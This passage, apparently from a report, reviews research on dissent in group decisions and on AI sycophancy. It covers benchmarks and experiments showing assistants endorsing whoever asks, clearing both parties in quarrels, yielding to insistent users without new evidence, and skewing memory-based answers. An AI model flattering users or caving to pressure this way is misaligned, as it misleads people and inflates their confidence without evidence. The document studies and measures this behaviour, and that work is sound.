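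The minority was plainly wrong about the slides, so the participants cannot have taken their ideas from it. But free association is very different from making a good decision. Unusual thoughts about candidate B help a hiring panel only if some of them bear on whether B can do the job.

Later tests gave mixed results. Peterson and Nemeth (1996), in *Focus versus flexibility*, found that minority influence encouraged people to look at an issue from several perspectives, while majority influence could help with tasks that required attention to one dimension. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, in *Group-level integrative complexity*, also found that dissent led groups to distinguish more perspectives, but going back over the discussion step by step, rather than dissent, helped groups combine them. The study had only 12 groups in each condition. Martin and Hewstone, in *Minority influence and optimal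 problem-solving*, gave people a problem with one of three possible solutions and then a second problem with a similar structure, and their result contradicted Nemeth's theory. So the claim that wrong dissent widens thinking has decent support, but it is much less secure than Asch's finding.

### Disagreement in hidden profiles

The hidden profile is a stricter test because it has a right answer. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement, but they tried to create it by giving members different facts, which often didn't produce it. At most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences.

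Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead asked people for their preferences before forming the groups. Their participants, students in Germany, played an airline's selection committee choosing a pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Every member read a partial sheet that listed three good and three bad points for the best candidate, but four good and only two bad for each rival. In a trial run, 11% of readers picked the best candidate from such a sheet.

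The experimenters then formed groups of three, told them that one candidate was clearly best and that each member had some facts the others lacked, and let them talk for as long as they liked.

| How the three members began | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, with nobody right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, with one member right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
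| Had all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The third row is the most surprising. In about half of these groups, the correct member faced two people who agreed with each other, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. The correct members had no better information than their colleagues and could not prove their case alone. They still succeeded about as often against a united pair as against two people who disagreed with each other.

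The second row is closer to Nemeth's idea, because nobody in those groups favoured the right answer at first. The difference from the first row is less certain. If disagreement had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about four times in a hundred.

Videotapes of the discussions suggest why disagreement helped. Groups whose members all agreed talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the available facts. In one of these groups, the members stated their preferences, found that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes, mentioned 71% of the facts and returned to them about twice as often. Their members also remembered more of what they learned from one another. The extra discussion brought up more facts about the best candidate, and how much a group said about that candidate accounted statistically for the better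 decisions.

Disagreement did little to stop groups from mentioning shared facts more often than unshared ones. It mainly affected what happened after facts were mentioned, as groups that disagreed were less inclined to keep repeating shared and welcome facts. Everyone in a divided group discussed the facts more thoroughly, and majority members did not change more than minority members, although Moscovici and Nemeth would have predicted that they would.

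The members who preferred the right candidate may have been unusually good judges, because the experimenters could not assign that preference at random. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which the best candidate was less clear-cut, found a weaker effect. In that study, 5% of groups with one dissenter solved the problem, compared with none of the groups that agreed and 50% of those in which all three members differed. The groups with three different preferences always included someone who was right. A single dissenter may therefore be enough only when the pooled facts point strongly one way.

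The figures suggest that it is a bad sign if the panel is unanimous before it meets. Disagreement seems to have helped by making members more willing to go back over the facts. An assistant that agreed with each member's initial view would leave the panel split, but it could still do harm if it made members less willing to re-examine the facts.

### Sincere objectors and assigned ones

A group that lacks disagreement might appoint someone to supply it. The Catholic Church did this formally from 1587, when it gave an official, the devil's advocate, the job of arguing against candidates for sainthood. Managers have often borrowed the idea. In principle, it gives a group the benefits of dissent without the resentment, because the dissenter is only doing an assigned job.

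Nemeth doubted that it worked and tested it in two experiments published in 2001. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives a first-person account of both.

In the first, by Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and Brown, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in an injury case, choosing from eight bands that ran from $1–75,000 to more than $525,000. The researchers knew from a trial run that participants would choose a low figure, and all of them stayed below $150,000. The messages each participant read were pre-programmed. Two of the supposed colleagues always agreed with her. The third either agreed too, argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion, or made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked that person to act as devil's advocate.

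Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers noted whether each thought was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read, and whether it supported her position or considered both sides. People who had faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, and these were balanced between the two sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position than those who had faced the sincere dissenter.

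One possible reason was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing authentic dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while a confederate typed the same scripted comments in every condition. Each participant then proposed as many solutions as possible.

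The third kind of devil's advocate differed from the authentic dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to argue her position. Both believed what they were arguing, everyone knew that they did, and their words were identical. Yet the participants who faced the authentic dissenter came up with more solutions and did better on a measure that combined number and quality. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ from one another in their effects.

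Nemeth's explanation is that playing a role takes no courage. When someone objects sincerely, and keeps objecting despite the others' disapproval, the others have a reason to think they may be wrong. An assigned objector would have objected whatever the facts were, so her objection gives them no such reason. Trying to persuade her is also pointless, since she cannot change her mind about a part she is playing, so her listeners may never have to work out a good answer. If Nemeth is right, AI-written objections may share this weakness, because few listeners will take them for sincere convictions.

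An assigned advocate may also think less hard about her case than someone who believes it, because she can stop once she has visibly done the job, while a believer has a reason to look for more arguments when the first ones fail. These experiments could not test this because all the dissenters' words were scripted. In a real meeting, the gap between authentic and assigned dissent might therefore be larger, or it might be smaller if a conscientious advocate finds arguments that a nervous dissenter would have kept to herself.

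### The case for assigning someone to object

Other researchers have found that devil's advocates improve decisions, including in two reviews cited by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (Schwenk, 1990; Katzenstein, 1996). *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared three methods in groups of middle managers working on strategic decisions. Some groups used a devil's advocate, some used dialectical inquiry, in which the objector also has to propose an alternative plan, and some sought consensus. The first two methods produced better decisions than consensus did and led members to re-examine their own assumptions more.

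*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's recommendations with those its members had made individually. Groups with assigned conflict did better than their best member had done alone, while consensus groups did not do significantly better than even their average member.

In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on hidden-profile tasks than groups that discussed freely, though they warned that the benefit might shrink when the profile is more deeply hidden.

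These findings conflict with Nemeth's less than they seem to. Schweiger and his colleagues compared devil's advocates with groups that had no organised dissent, while Nemeth mainly compared them with sincere dissenters. An assigned objector can be less useful than a sincere one and still be better than none. In Nemeth's first experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate had more defensive thoughts than people who faced authentic dissent, but this does not establish that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissent. The studies also used different measures, since Nemeth's experiments counted thoughts and solutions, whereas the management studies evaluated decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that a devil's advocate procedure gives a discussion more structure, which might explain some of the benefit.

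*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups began in agreement and others had one member who disagreed, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they favoured. Real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did, and members' confidence explained part of the difference. Confidence matters here because agreeable AI assistants might increase it without giving people any new facts.

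In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied when groups stop backing a losing course by having them decide repeatedly how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups persisted less when they had real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role helped members who already disagreed to say so, in which case assigned dissent would work best alongside real disagreement. A panel should not expect an appointed critic to replace a member who really disagrees.

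### What dissent costs

The persistence that makes a dissenter convincing can also lead the group to ignore or reject them. In a 1951 experiment, Schachter placed three confederates in discussion groups. One always agreed with the majority, one disagreed at first and then came round, and one disagreed throughout. The other members directed more and more of their remarks at the persistent dissenter to win him over, and the more cohesive groups eventually rejected him. Butera and colleagues cite later work by Wolf, in which consistent dissenters also had less influence in cohesive groups, especially when the group could easily exclude them. Dissenters may therefore find it hardest to persuade a close-knit team through persistence.

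People may also think less of the dissenter's ability. Moscovici and Personnaz's participants tended to see the same confederate as more convincing when she represented a minority and more competent when she represented a majority, though neither difference was statistically reliable. A member who has to work with these colleagues next year may reasonably decide that one appointment is not worth dissenting over.

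Dissent has drawbacks for the group too. Disagreement added about ten minutes to discussions in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' study, a small delay if it prevents a bad appointment. Bad feeling may be a bigger problem. Waddell and colleagues found more personal friction in groups with a devil's advocate, even though the role is supposed to prevent it, and they warned that this could make a good decision harder to carry out. The managers in Schweiger and colleagues' study accepted their decisions less readily after assigned conflict than after seeking consensus. As they gained experience of the three methods, their reactions improved and they made better decisions in less time.

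## How often assistants agree with whoever is asking

The more often real assistants would endorse whichever candidate the person asking prefers, the more worrying the panel's example is. Researchers have tested this tendency mostly with personal quarrels and quiz questions. The results vary with the model, how people access it and what it has stored about them.

### Why models learn to agree

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two replies to the same message. This training makes replies like the preferred one more likely, so if the raters favour agreement, the model learns to agree. According to *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), Sharma and colleagues (2023) linked models' tendency to adopt users' views to human and automated ratings that rewarded agreement.

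*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same reward in existing collections of comparisons. In replies to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective, against 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred replies were also slightly more likely to be indirect (58% against 54%). These gaps are small, though training may widen them by applying the same preference many thousands of times. They also don't explain why models accepted the user's framing of the situation in 88% of their answers to general advice questions, compared with 60% for people, because preferred replies were no more likely than rejected ones to accept it.

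Training assistants to sound friendly probably also makes them agree more often. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models on the result. They asked the models questions with checkable answers about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. On average, the warm versions were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

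The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, to check that retraining itself had not caused the warm models' extra errors. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may have differed in more than warmth, but the contrast is strong evidence that a friendlier manner can make a model less accurate. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

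### Clearing both sides of a quarrel

ELEPHANT is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for comparing models. The part closest to the panel's situation measures moral sycophancy. It uses posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers judge whether the writer was at fault. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which readers had found the writer not at fault, and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other party's side. The model under test reads each version separately and must say only whether its writer is at fault.

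In the first version of one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the second, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out with her colleagues. If the model tells both of them that they did nothing wrong, the pair counts as morally sycophantic. A model's score is the share of pairs in which this happens.

The average across 11 models was 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. The seven models with downloadable weights ranged from 49% to 68%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

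The method's advantage is that nobody has to decide who was right. A model with unusual views about parenting might always side with the mother, but it would then blame the teenager in the first version, so it would not clear both parties. The score can still mislead. A model that blamed every writer would score zero but be useless as an adviser. A model that cleared 70% of writers at random would clear both parties in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) without responding to anything about the user.

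In one experiment, the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared to be a party to the quarrel. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and the rate for Llama-70B, one of the downloadable models, rose from 67% to 68%. The models may have inferred that the user was involved, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that a model tends to accept the only account it has. If so, panel members who each described the vacancy in their own way could receive conflicting endorsements even from an assistant that doesn't tend to flatter them.

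The retold stories are a further weakness. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52% of them had lost important details. If a retelling leaves out what someone did wrong, a model may reasonably clear that person. Using only faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 points, but it remained substantial. The published percentages are therefore probably too high, though comparisons between models or settings that use the same pairs are less affected.

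### The same model in an app and through an interface

Of 113 sycophancy studies in a review cited by Klem and Peters, 96% relied mainly on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send text directly to a model. Most of the public uses an app or website, where the company adds its own instructions and other features. Klem and Peters therefore ran ELEPHANT's tests both ways on four models in April and May 2026, collecting 57,000 responses.

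To measure moral sycophancy, they used 1,000 pairs of stories. They submitted each story once through the API at its default settings and three times in the app, starting a new conversation each time. They also used posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed, to measure how often a model accepted the writer's framing of events.

| Model | Cleared both parties, API | Cleared both parties, app | Accepted framing, API | Accepted framing, app |
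|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | 45% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% | 63% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% | 62% | 63% |

ChatGPT cleared both parties 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. Claude and Gemini also did so more often in the app, but DeepSeek did so 39 points less often. API results alone would therefore make DeepSeek look far more sycophantic than ChatGPT, although the two apps behaved almost alike.

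These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. In 91% of cases the app gave the same result for a pair all three times, and setting the API to its least random mode did not change the pattern for any of the three models that allowed it. The cause is less certain. The apps may have instructions that ask for warmth, which would fit what Ibrahim and colleagues found, but Klem and Peters could not see the instructions or isolate the effect of any one feature. They suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but this is speculative because the same company makes both versions.

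The app figures better indicate what panel members would encounter if they used a public chatbot at home. An employer that builds its own assistant on an API will add its own instructions, so neither set of figures necessarily applies to its staff.

### Why rankings disagree

Gemini was the least sycophantic model in ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic in SycEval, an earlier benchmark that measures different behaviour. In SycEval, a model answers a mathematics or medical question, a challenger disputes the answer, and the researchers record whether the answer changes. A model that keeps its answer when challenged may still reassure everyone who describes a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues note a similar mismatch between two Llama models. The smaller model had twice the larger one's rate of factual sycophancy but about the same level of social sycophancy.

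Pulipaka and colleagues argue that benchmarks also penalise some good replies. They repeated SycEval's strongest challenge on 400 questions, and a modern model used as the grader flagged 40 answers as sycophantic. In nine of those, the tested model had corrected a mistake. In another 11, it had kept its correct answer, but the grader misread the reply. An older grader flagged 93 answers in the same set of replies.

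Pulipaka and colleagues argue that ELEPHANT can count warmth as flattery. One of its three scores for single replies records whether the reply validates the user. The researchers wrote 50 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair shared a sympathetic opening and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts supported and the other flattered the user. For example, both replies to a parent who would not let unvaccinated grandparents hold a newborn began by acknowledging the stress. One then explained that the parent was applying the rule unfairly, while the other praised the parent and called the grandparents selfish. ELEPHANT's validation score flagged all 50 sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. The researchers' own automated judge also flagged 48 flattering replies, but none of the sound ones.

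Some of that success is unsurprising because they designed both the replies and the judge. They did not test the paired stories, so their criticism does not undermine the moral sycophancy results. Those results also don't depend on a grader, because the model answers with a fixed verdict. The framing figures in the table do depend on one and are less reliable. Klem and Peters had two people check a sample, and of the replies on which both people agreed, 30% accepted the user's framing, while the automated grader counted 52%.

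An overall sycophancy score can also hide changes that cancel out. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues trained small open models to express the typical opinions of particular demographic groups (*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, 2026). Different measures of sycophancy often moved in opposite directions, so a model could become more compliant in substance even as its style became less accommodating.

### Pressure over several messages

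FIGS (Factual Integrity and Grounded Support) tests how an assistant responds when a user dislikes its first answer and pushes back. A second model plays this user, sending five messages and adapting its arguments to each reply. An automated judge separately scores sycophancy and whether the assistant acknowledges the feelings and circumstances the user has shared.

To illustrate the rules, Pulipaka and colleagues describe a team lead who suspects, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. The assistant is sycophantic if it first points out the lack of evidence but then calls the delay deliberate because the lead insists on support. It may sympathise with the lead's frustration without penalty. If the lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits sabotage, the assistant should change its view.

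Under an ordinary set of instructions, eight models available in September 2026 failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. GPT-6-Astra failed 27%. The most common failure was giving way when the user insisted without offering new evidence, and 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They also made two versions of each and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept the version it failed. The rates therefore do not estimate how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use.

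None of the eight models ever failed to update when the evidence called for it, so the fifth panel member's assistant would probably take her fact into account. The risk is that a member with no new fact will argue with the assistant until it says B is clearly better.

FIGS, unusually, includes a set of scenarios about work and organisations. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in those about science and technology, with work somewhere in between. Even the work scenarios test only whether an assistant is fair to the evidence in the conversation, so an assistant could score perfectly on all these benchmarks without ever mentioning that a colleague might know something else.

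### What stored memories add

Some assistants keep notes on past conversations and consult them later. The user's opinion can then influence an answer even when the new question contains no hint of it.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with simulated conversations in which a user voiced a plausible mistake about science, medicine or morals. They later asked a model a question on the same subject, giving it either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory products had made from it. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no history.

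On moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% with the full conversation and between 18% and 41% with the memory products. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, one of these products. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate never exceeded 4%.

The notes seem to do this by keeping what the user said and omitting the reply. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the earlier assistant had supported the user's mistake (44%) or criticised it (42%), but it fell to 7% if the user had accepted the correction. Notes of a correct belief had just as strong an effect, turning 72% to 87% of initially wrong moral answers into right ones.

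A panel member who has spent weeks telling an assistant why B looks promising might therefore get a biased answer on the last evening, even to a carefully neutral question. The evidence is indirect, since the test covered add-on products for developers, and the memory built into a public chatbot may work differently. The problem also looks fixable, as Bensal and colleagues report that sycophancy fell substantially, with no loss of factual recall, when the notes included the assistant's side of the conversation or summarised the whole exchange.

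### What makes assistants agree less

Developers can discourage agreement with the same kind of training that rewards it. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer validating replies where people had validated the user and unvalidating replies elsewhere. They did the same for indirectness and framing. On posts whose writers were at fault, the model validated the writer 58 percentage points more often than people did before it was trained, and 21 points more often afterwards. The gap for indirect replies fell from 75 points to 11, but the gap for accepting the user's framing fell only from 35 to 29. Separate training on dilemmas about particular values reduced moral sycophancy, and the best version, which emphasised responsibility, cleared both parties of wrongdoing in 23% of pairs.

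Models that reason at length before answering may also be more consistent. Wang found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, cleared both parties 49% of the time, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3. But 49% is still high, and this comparison covers only two models.

Users can change the question instead. The third-person rewording hardly altered GPT-4o's verdicts, but it did change the tone. GPT-4o's rate of validating replies fell from 76 points above the human rate to 32 points above. This could mislead a user, because the answer sounds more detached while the judgment stays much the same. Asking for two opposite perspectives did more to reduce GPT-4o's acceptance of the writer's framing. On posts whose writers were at fault, its excess acceptance fell from 34 points to 16. A panel member could similarly ask for the best case for each candidate without saying which one she prefers, although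 Cheng and colleagues warn that people may not want opposing views on sensitive matters.

System instructions, which a company or developer gives a model before the conversation starts, had the largest measured effects, but they do not always work as intended. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less validating where appropriate, its excess of validating replies rose from 76 to 92 points. Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with detailed instructions to put accuracy first, which reduced the failure rate on the sycophancy scenarios from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27% to 3% for GPT-6-Astra.

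The same instructions made the models less likely to acknowledge what the user had shared. In scenarios that tested this, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42% and GPT-6-Astra's from 1% to 16%. If the fifth member confided that she was nervous about contradicting four colleagues, such an assistant might assess her evidence correctly but ignore her nervousness.

Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tried them on four models. Sycophancy fell by roughly half or more, to 25% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-6-Astra, and each model failed at most two of the 110 scenarios about acknowledging the user. The researchers tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so an employer that copies them should assume a smaller improvement until it has tested them on its own staff's questions.

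## What an agreeing assistant does to one person's judgment

Assistants often agree with whoever is asking, but this affects the hiring panel only if it changes what members think or do. A member might see through the agreement, or enjoy it and think no more about it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that agreeable assistants make people more confident in themselves. The experiment that covered the widest range of decisions found that advice from a mildly sycophantic assistant moved people away from their first leanings.

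### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

An agreeable assistant can mislead even a user who is neither vain nor biased. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) imagine a user who revises her beliefs by following probability theory exactly and has no wish to be proved right. Her only mistake is to think that the assistant's examples come from the world at large, when the assistant has picked them to fit what she told it.

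She gives each hypothesis *h* a probability, *p*(*h*), and tells the assistant one hypothesis as her guess, *g*. Under the model's assumptions, the chance that she names a hypothesis equals the probability she gives it, so if she thinks one is 70% likely, there is a 70% chance that she names it.

An unbiased assistant ignores her guess and replies with examples from the world. Each example makes her more confident in the hypotheses that predicted it, so over many examples she comes to favour the hypothesis that fits the world best. If she is considering the true hypothesis, she ends up almost certain of it.

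A sycophantic assistant replies with an example, *d*, of the kind she would expect to see if her guess were true. It therefore produces *d* with probability *p*(*d* | *g*). She takes the example for independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief:

*p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *S*(*d*)

*S*(*d*) is the sum of *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) over all her hypotheses, which is how likely she thought she was to see *d*. It is also how often the assistant produces *d* for users like her, because they name each hypothesis with probability *p*(*h*). The average belief in *h* after the exchange is the revised belief multiplied by *S*(*d*), summed over every possible example. Multiplying by *S*(*d*) cancels the *S*(*d*) in the denominator of the revised belief, which leaves *p*(*h*) multiplied by the sum of *p*(*d* | *h*) over all examples. That sum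 is 1, so the average belief is still *p*(*h*), the same as before anyone consulted the assistant.

Individual users' beliefs do change, however. Suppose that 100 people each give candidate B a 70% chance of being the better choice and A a 30% chance, and that 80% of the evidence favours whichever candidate really is better. Seventy of them name B to the assistant and 30 name A. After each person sees one example chosen to match the candidate they named, those who named B give B an average chance of 80%, up from 70%, and those who named A give A an average chance of 52%, up from 30%. Across all 100 people, the average belief in B is still 70%. After many more such examples, 70 people are certain that B is better and 30 are certain that A is, but the group has learned nothing about the candidates. If A were the better candidate and the examples had come from real evidence instead, all 100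 would have ended up favouring A.

The average belief stays the same only because people name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 named the candidate they thought likelier, they would all name B, and the average belief in B would rise to 80% after one example and approach certainty with more. The four panel members who have read the same file and lean the same way are closer to this second case.

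The user must also be unaware that the assistant would find support for any guess. If she knew, she would ignore its examples and keep her original belief.

### A rule about three numbers

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason showed people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to discover its rule by proposing sequences of their own. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically try 8-10-12, learn that it fitted and feel encouraged. But Wason's rule was only that the numbers increase, so such tests kept confirming a guess that was too narrow.

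In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, and an AI assistant supplied the sequences. The 557 participants went through three rounds. In each, they saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. GPT-5.1 ran all the conversations, under one of five sets of instructions:

| What the assistant had to do | Participants who found the rule |
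|---|---|
| Show even numbers from a random list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Show even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Show even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no further instructions | 5.9% |

The assistant with no further instructions did about as badly as the one told to confirm every guess. Its users' confidence also rose by 5.4 points between the first and last rounds, compared with 9.5 points for users of the confirming assistant. Confidence fell by 20.6 points when the sequences contradicted the guess and by 56.8 points when they came from the random list. Most people who saw random sequences still failed to find the rule, but they had stopped believing in a wrong one.

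People whose assistant only praised them found the rule twice as often as those with the unmodified assistant, but that was roughly 12 people against six, which could easily be chance. The result gives no sign that praise alone did the damage. In the model, the damage comes from the choice of examples, and an assistant can choose examples badly while sounding neutral.

Batista and Griffiths had also predicted that people would find the rule less often with confirming sequences than with contradicting ones, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically reliable. This may be because a sequence that contradicts a guess can still be a poor clue. For someone who guessed "goes up by two", the contradicting assistant might show 2-8-14, which still rises in equal steps. Dropout was also uneven, as about 16% of people who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared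 with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. If the most confused people left, the results somewhat overstate how well random sequences worked, though this could hardly account for a fivefold difference.

The choice of comparison matters more, because nobody played the game without an assistant. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether using the unmodified assistant was worse than having no assistant. It was much worse than using a source that gives an unbiased sample of true examples, but a panel choosing between two candidates has no such source.

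### Quarrels and politics

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on how validation affects people in a quarrel. Some of the researchers also worked on the ELEPHANT benchmark. In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written a post about a dispute in which Reddit users had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. They then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them.

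Endorsement made people more convinced that they were in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had been endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had met disapproval.

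A warmer, more human tone made no difference to these judgments, and neither did telling people that a person had written the reply. The content may have mattered because endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The experiments compare endorsement with disapproval, so they cannot show whether endorsement raised people's conviction, disapproval lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies for approval. No outside judge had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people may have been right to become more certain. In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they steered people towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly because beliefs about these are easier to shift.

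Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did have a neutral comparison. Their three experiments involved 3,285 people and four political topics. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to a version of GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some with one instructed to question their views, and some with an unmodified one. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

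Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The shifts are small, but they followed a single short conversation on a subject most Americans have already thought about. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the unmodified GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

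A later experiment separated the effects of validation and facts by having chatbots support or challenge users either with facts or without them. When the chatbots offered facts, people's attitudes ended up more extreme after talking to the supportive one than the challenging one. Without facts, there was no such difference, though validation did affect how much people enjoyed the conversation. A list of B's strengths that leaves out A's might therefore sway a panel member even if her assistant's praise, though enjoyable, does not.

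People also misjudged which chatbots were biased. In Rathje and colleagues' study, participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described an assistant that had merely echoed them as "objective" or "fair". The hypothetical user in Batista and Griffiths's paper makes the same mistake.

### Thirty decisions with and without advice

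Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared choices people made with an assistant's advice to choices made without advice. They took 30 decisions from earlier research, so they could not pick tasks likely to produce a particular result. For example, participants had to share money with a stranger, invest some for a year, estimate a tax bill, or say how far they supported a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. Most decisions affected what participants earned.

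Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten of these decisions. They read the task, answered two comprehension questions, and said which way they were leaning. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to decide without any chat, after talking with an ordinary assistant, or after talking with one that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The conversations lasted about three minutes, and the suggested opening message included the person's leaning.

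The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and in each of the 30 tasks it agreed with and flattered users on average. It also does not seem to have been less sycophantic than most models. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, every one favoured the user's leaning, and about 65% did so less strongly than the ordinary assistant.

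If this sycophancy distorted decisions, people who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart after talking to the assistant. In fact, they ended up closer together. The table shows the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely choices normally varied in each task:

| Condition | Shift among people leaning towards the higher choice | Shift among people leaning towards the lower choice | Final gap between the two groups |
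|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary assistant | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic assistant | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The effect was in the same direction in 25 of the 30 tasks, and at least marginally significant in ten of them. Only one task, setting a price for two bags of coffee, gave a marginally significant result in the opposite direction, which is no more than chance would produce. The effect did not differ reliably between moral and non-moral decisions, or between decisions with a correct answer and those that depended on preference.

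The extra instruction raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% and removed almost all of the narrowing. The small remaining difference between the more sycophantic assistant and no chat could be chance. Sycophancy therefore influenced people in the direction some researchers had feared, but even the more sycophantic assistant only cancelled the benefit of advice and did not push people further towards their first leaning.

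Most experts surveyed did not expect this result. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields for predictions, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would drive choices apart. Only six predicted both that the assistant would bring choices together and that sycophancy would work against that effect.

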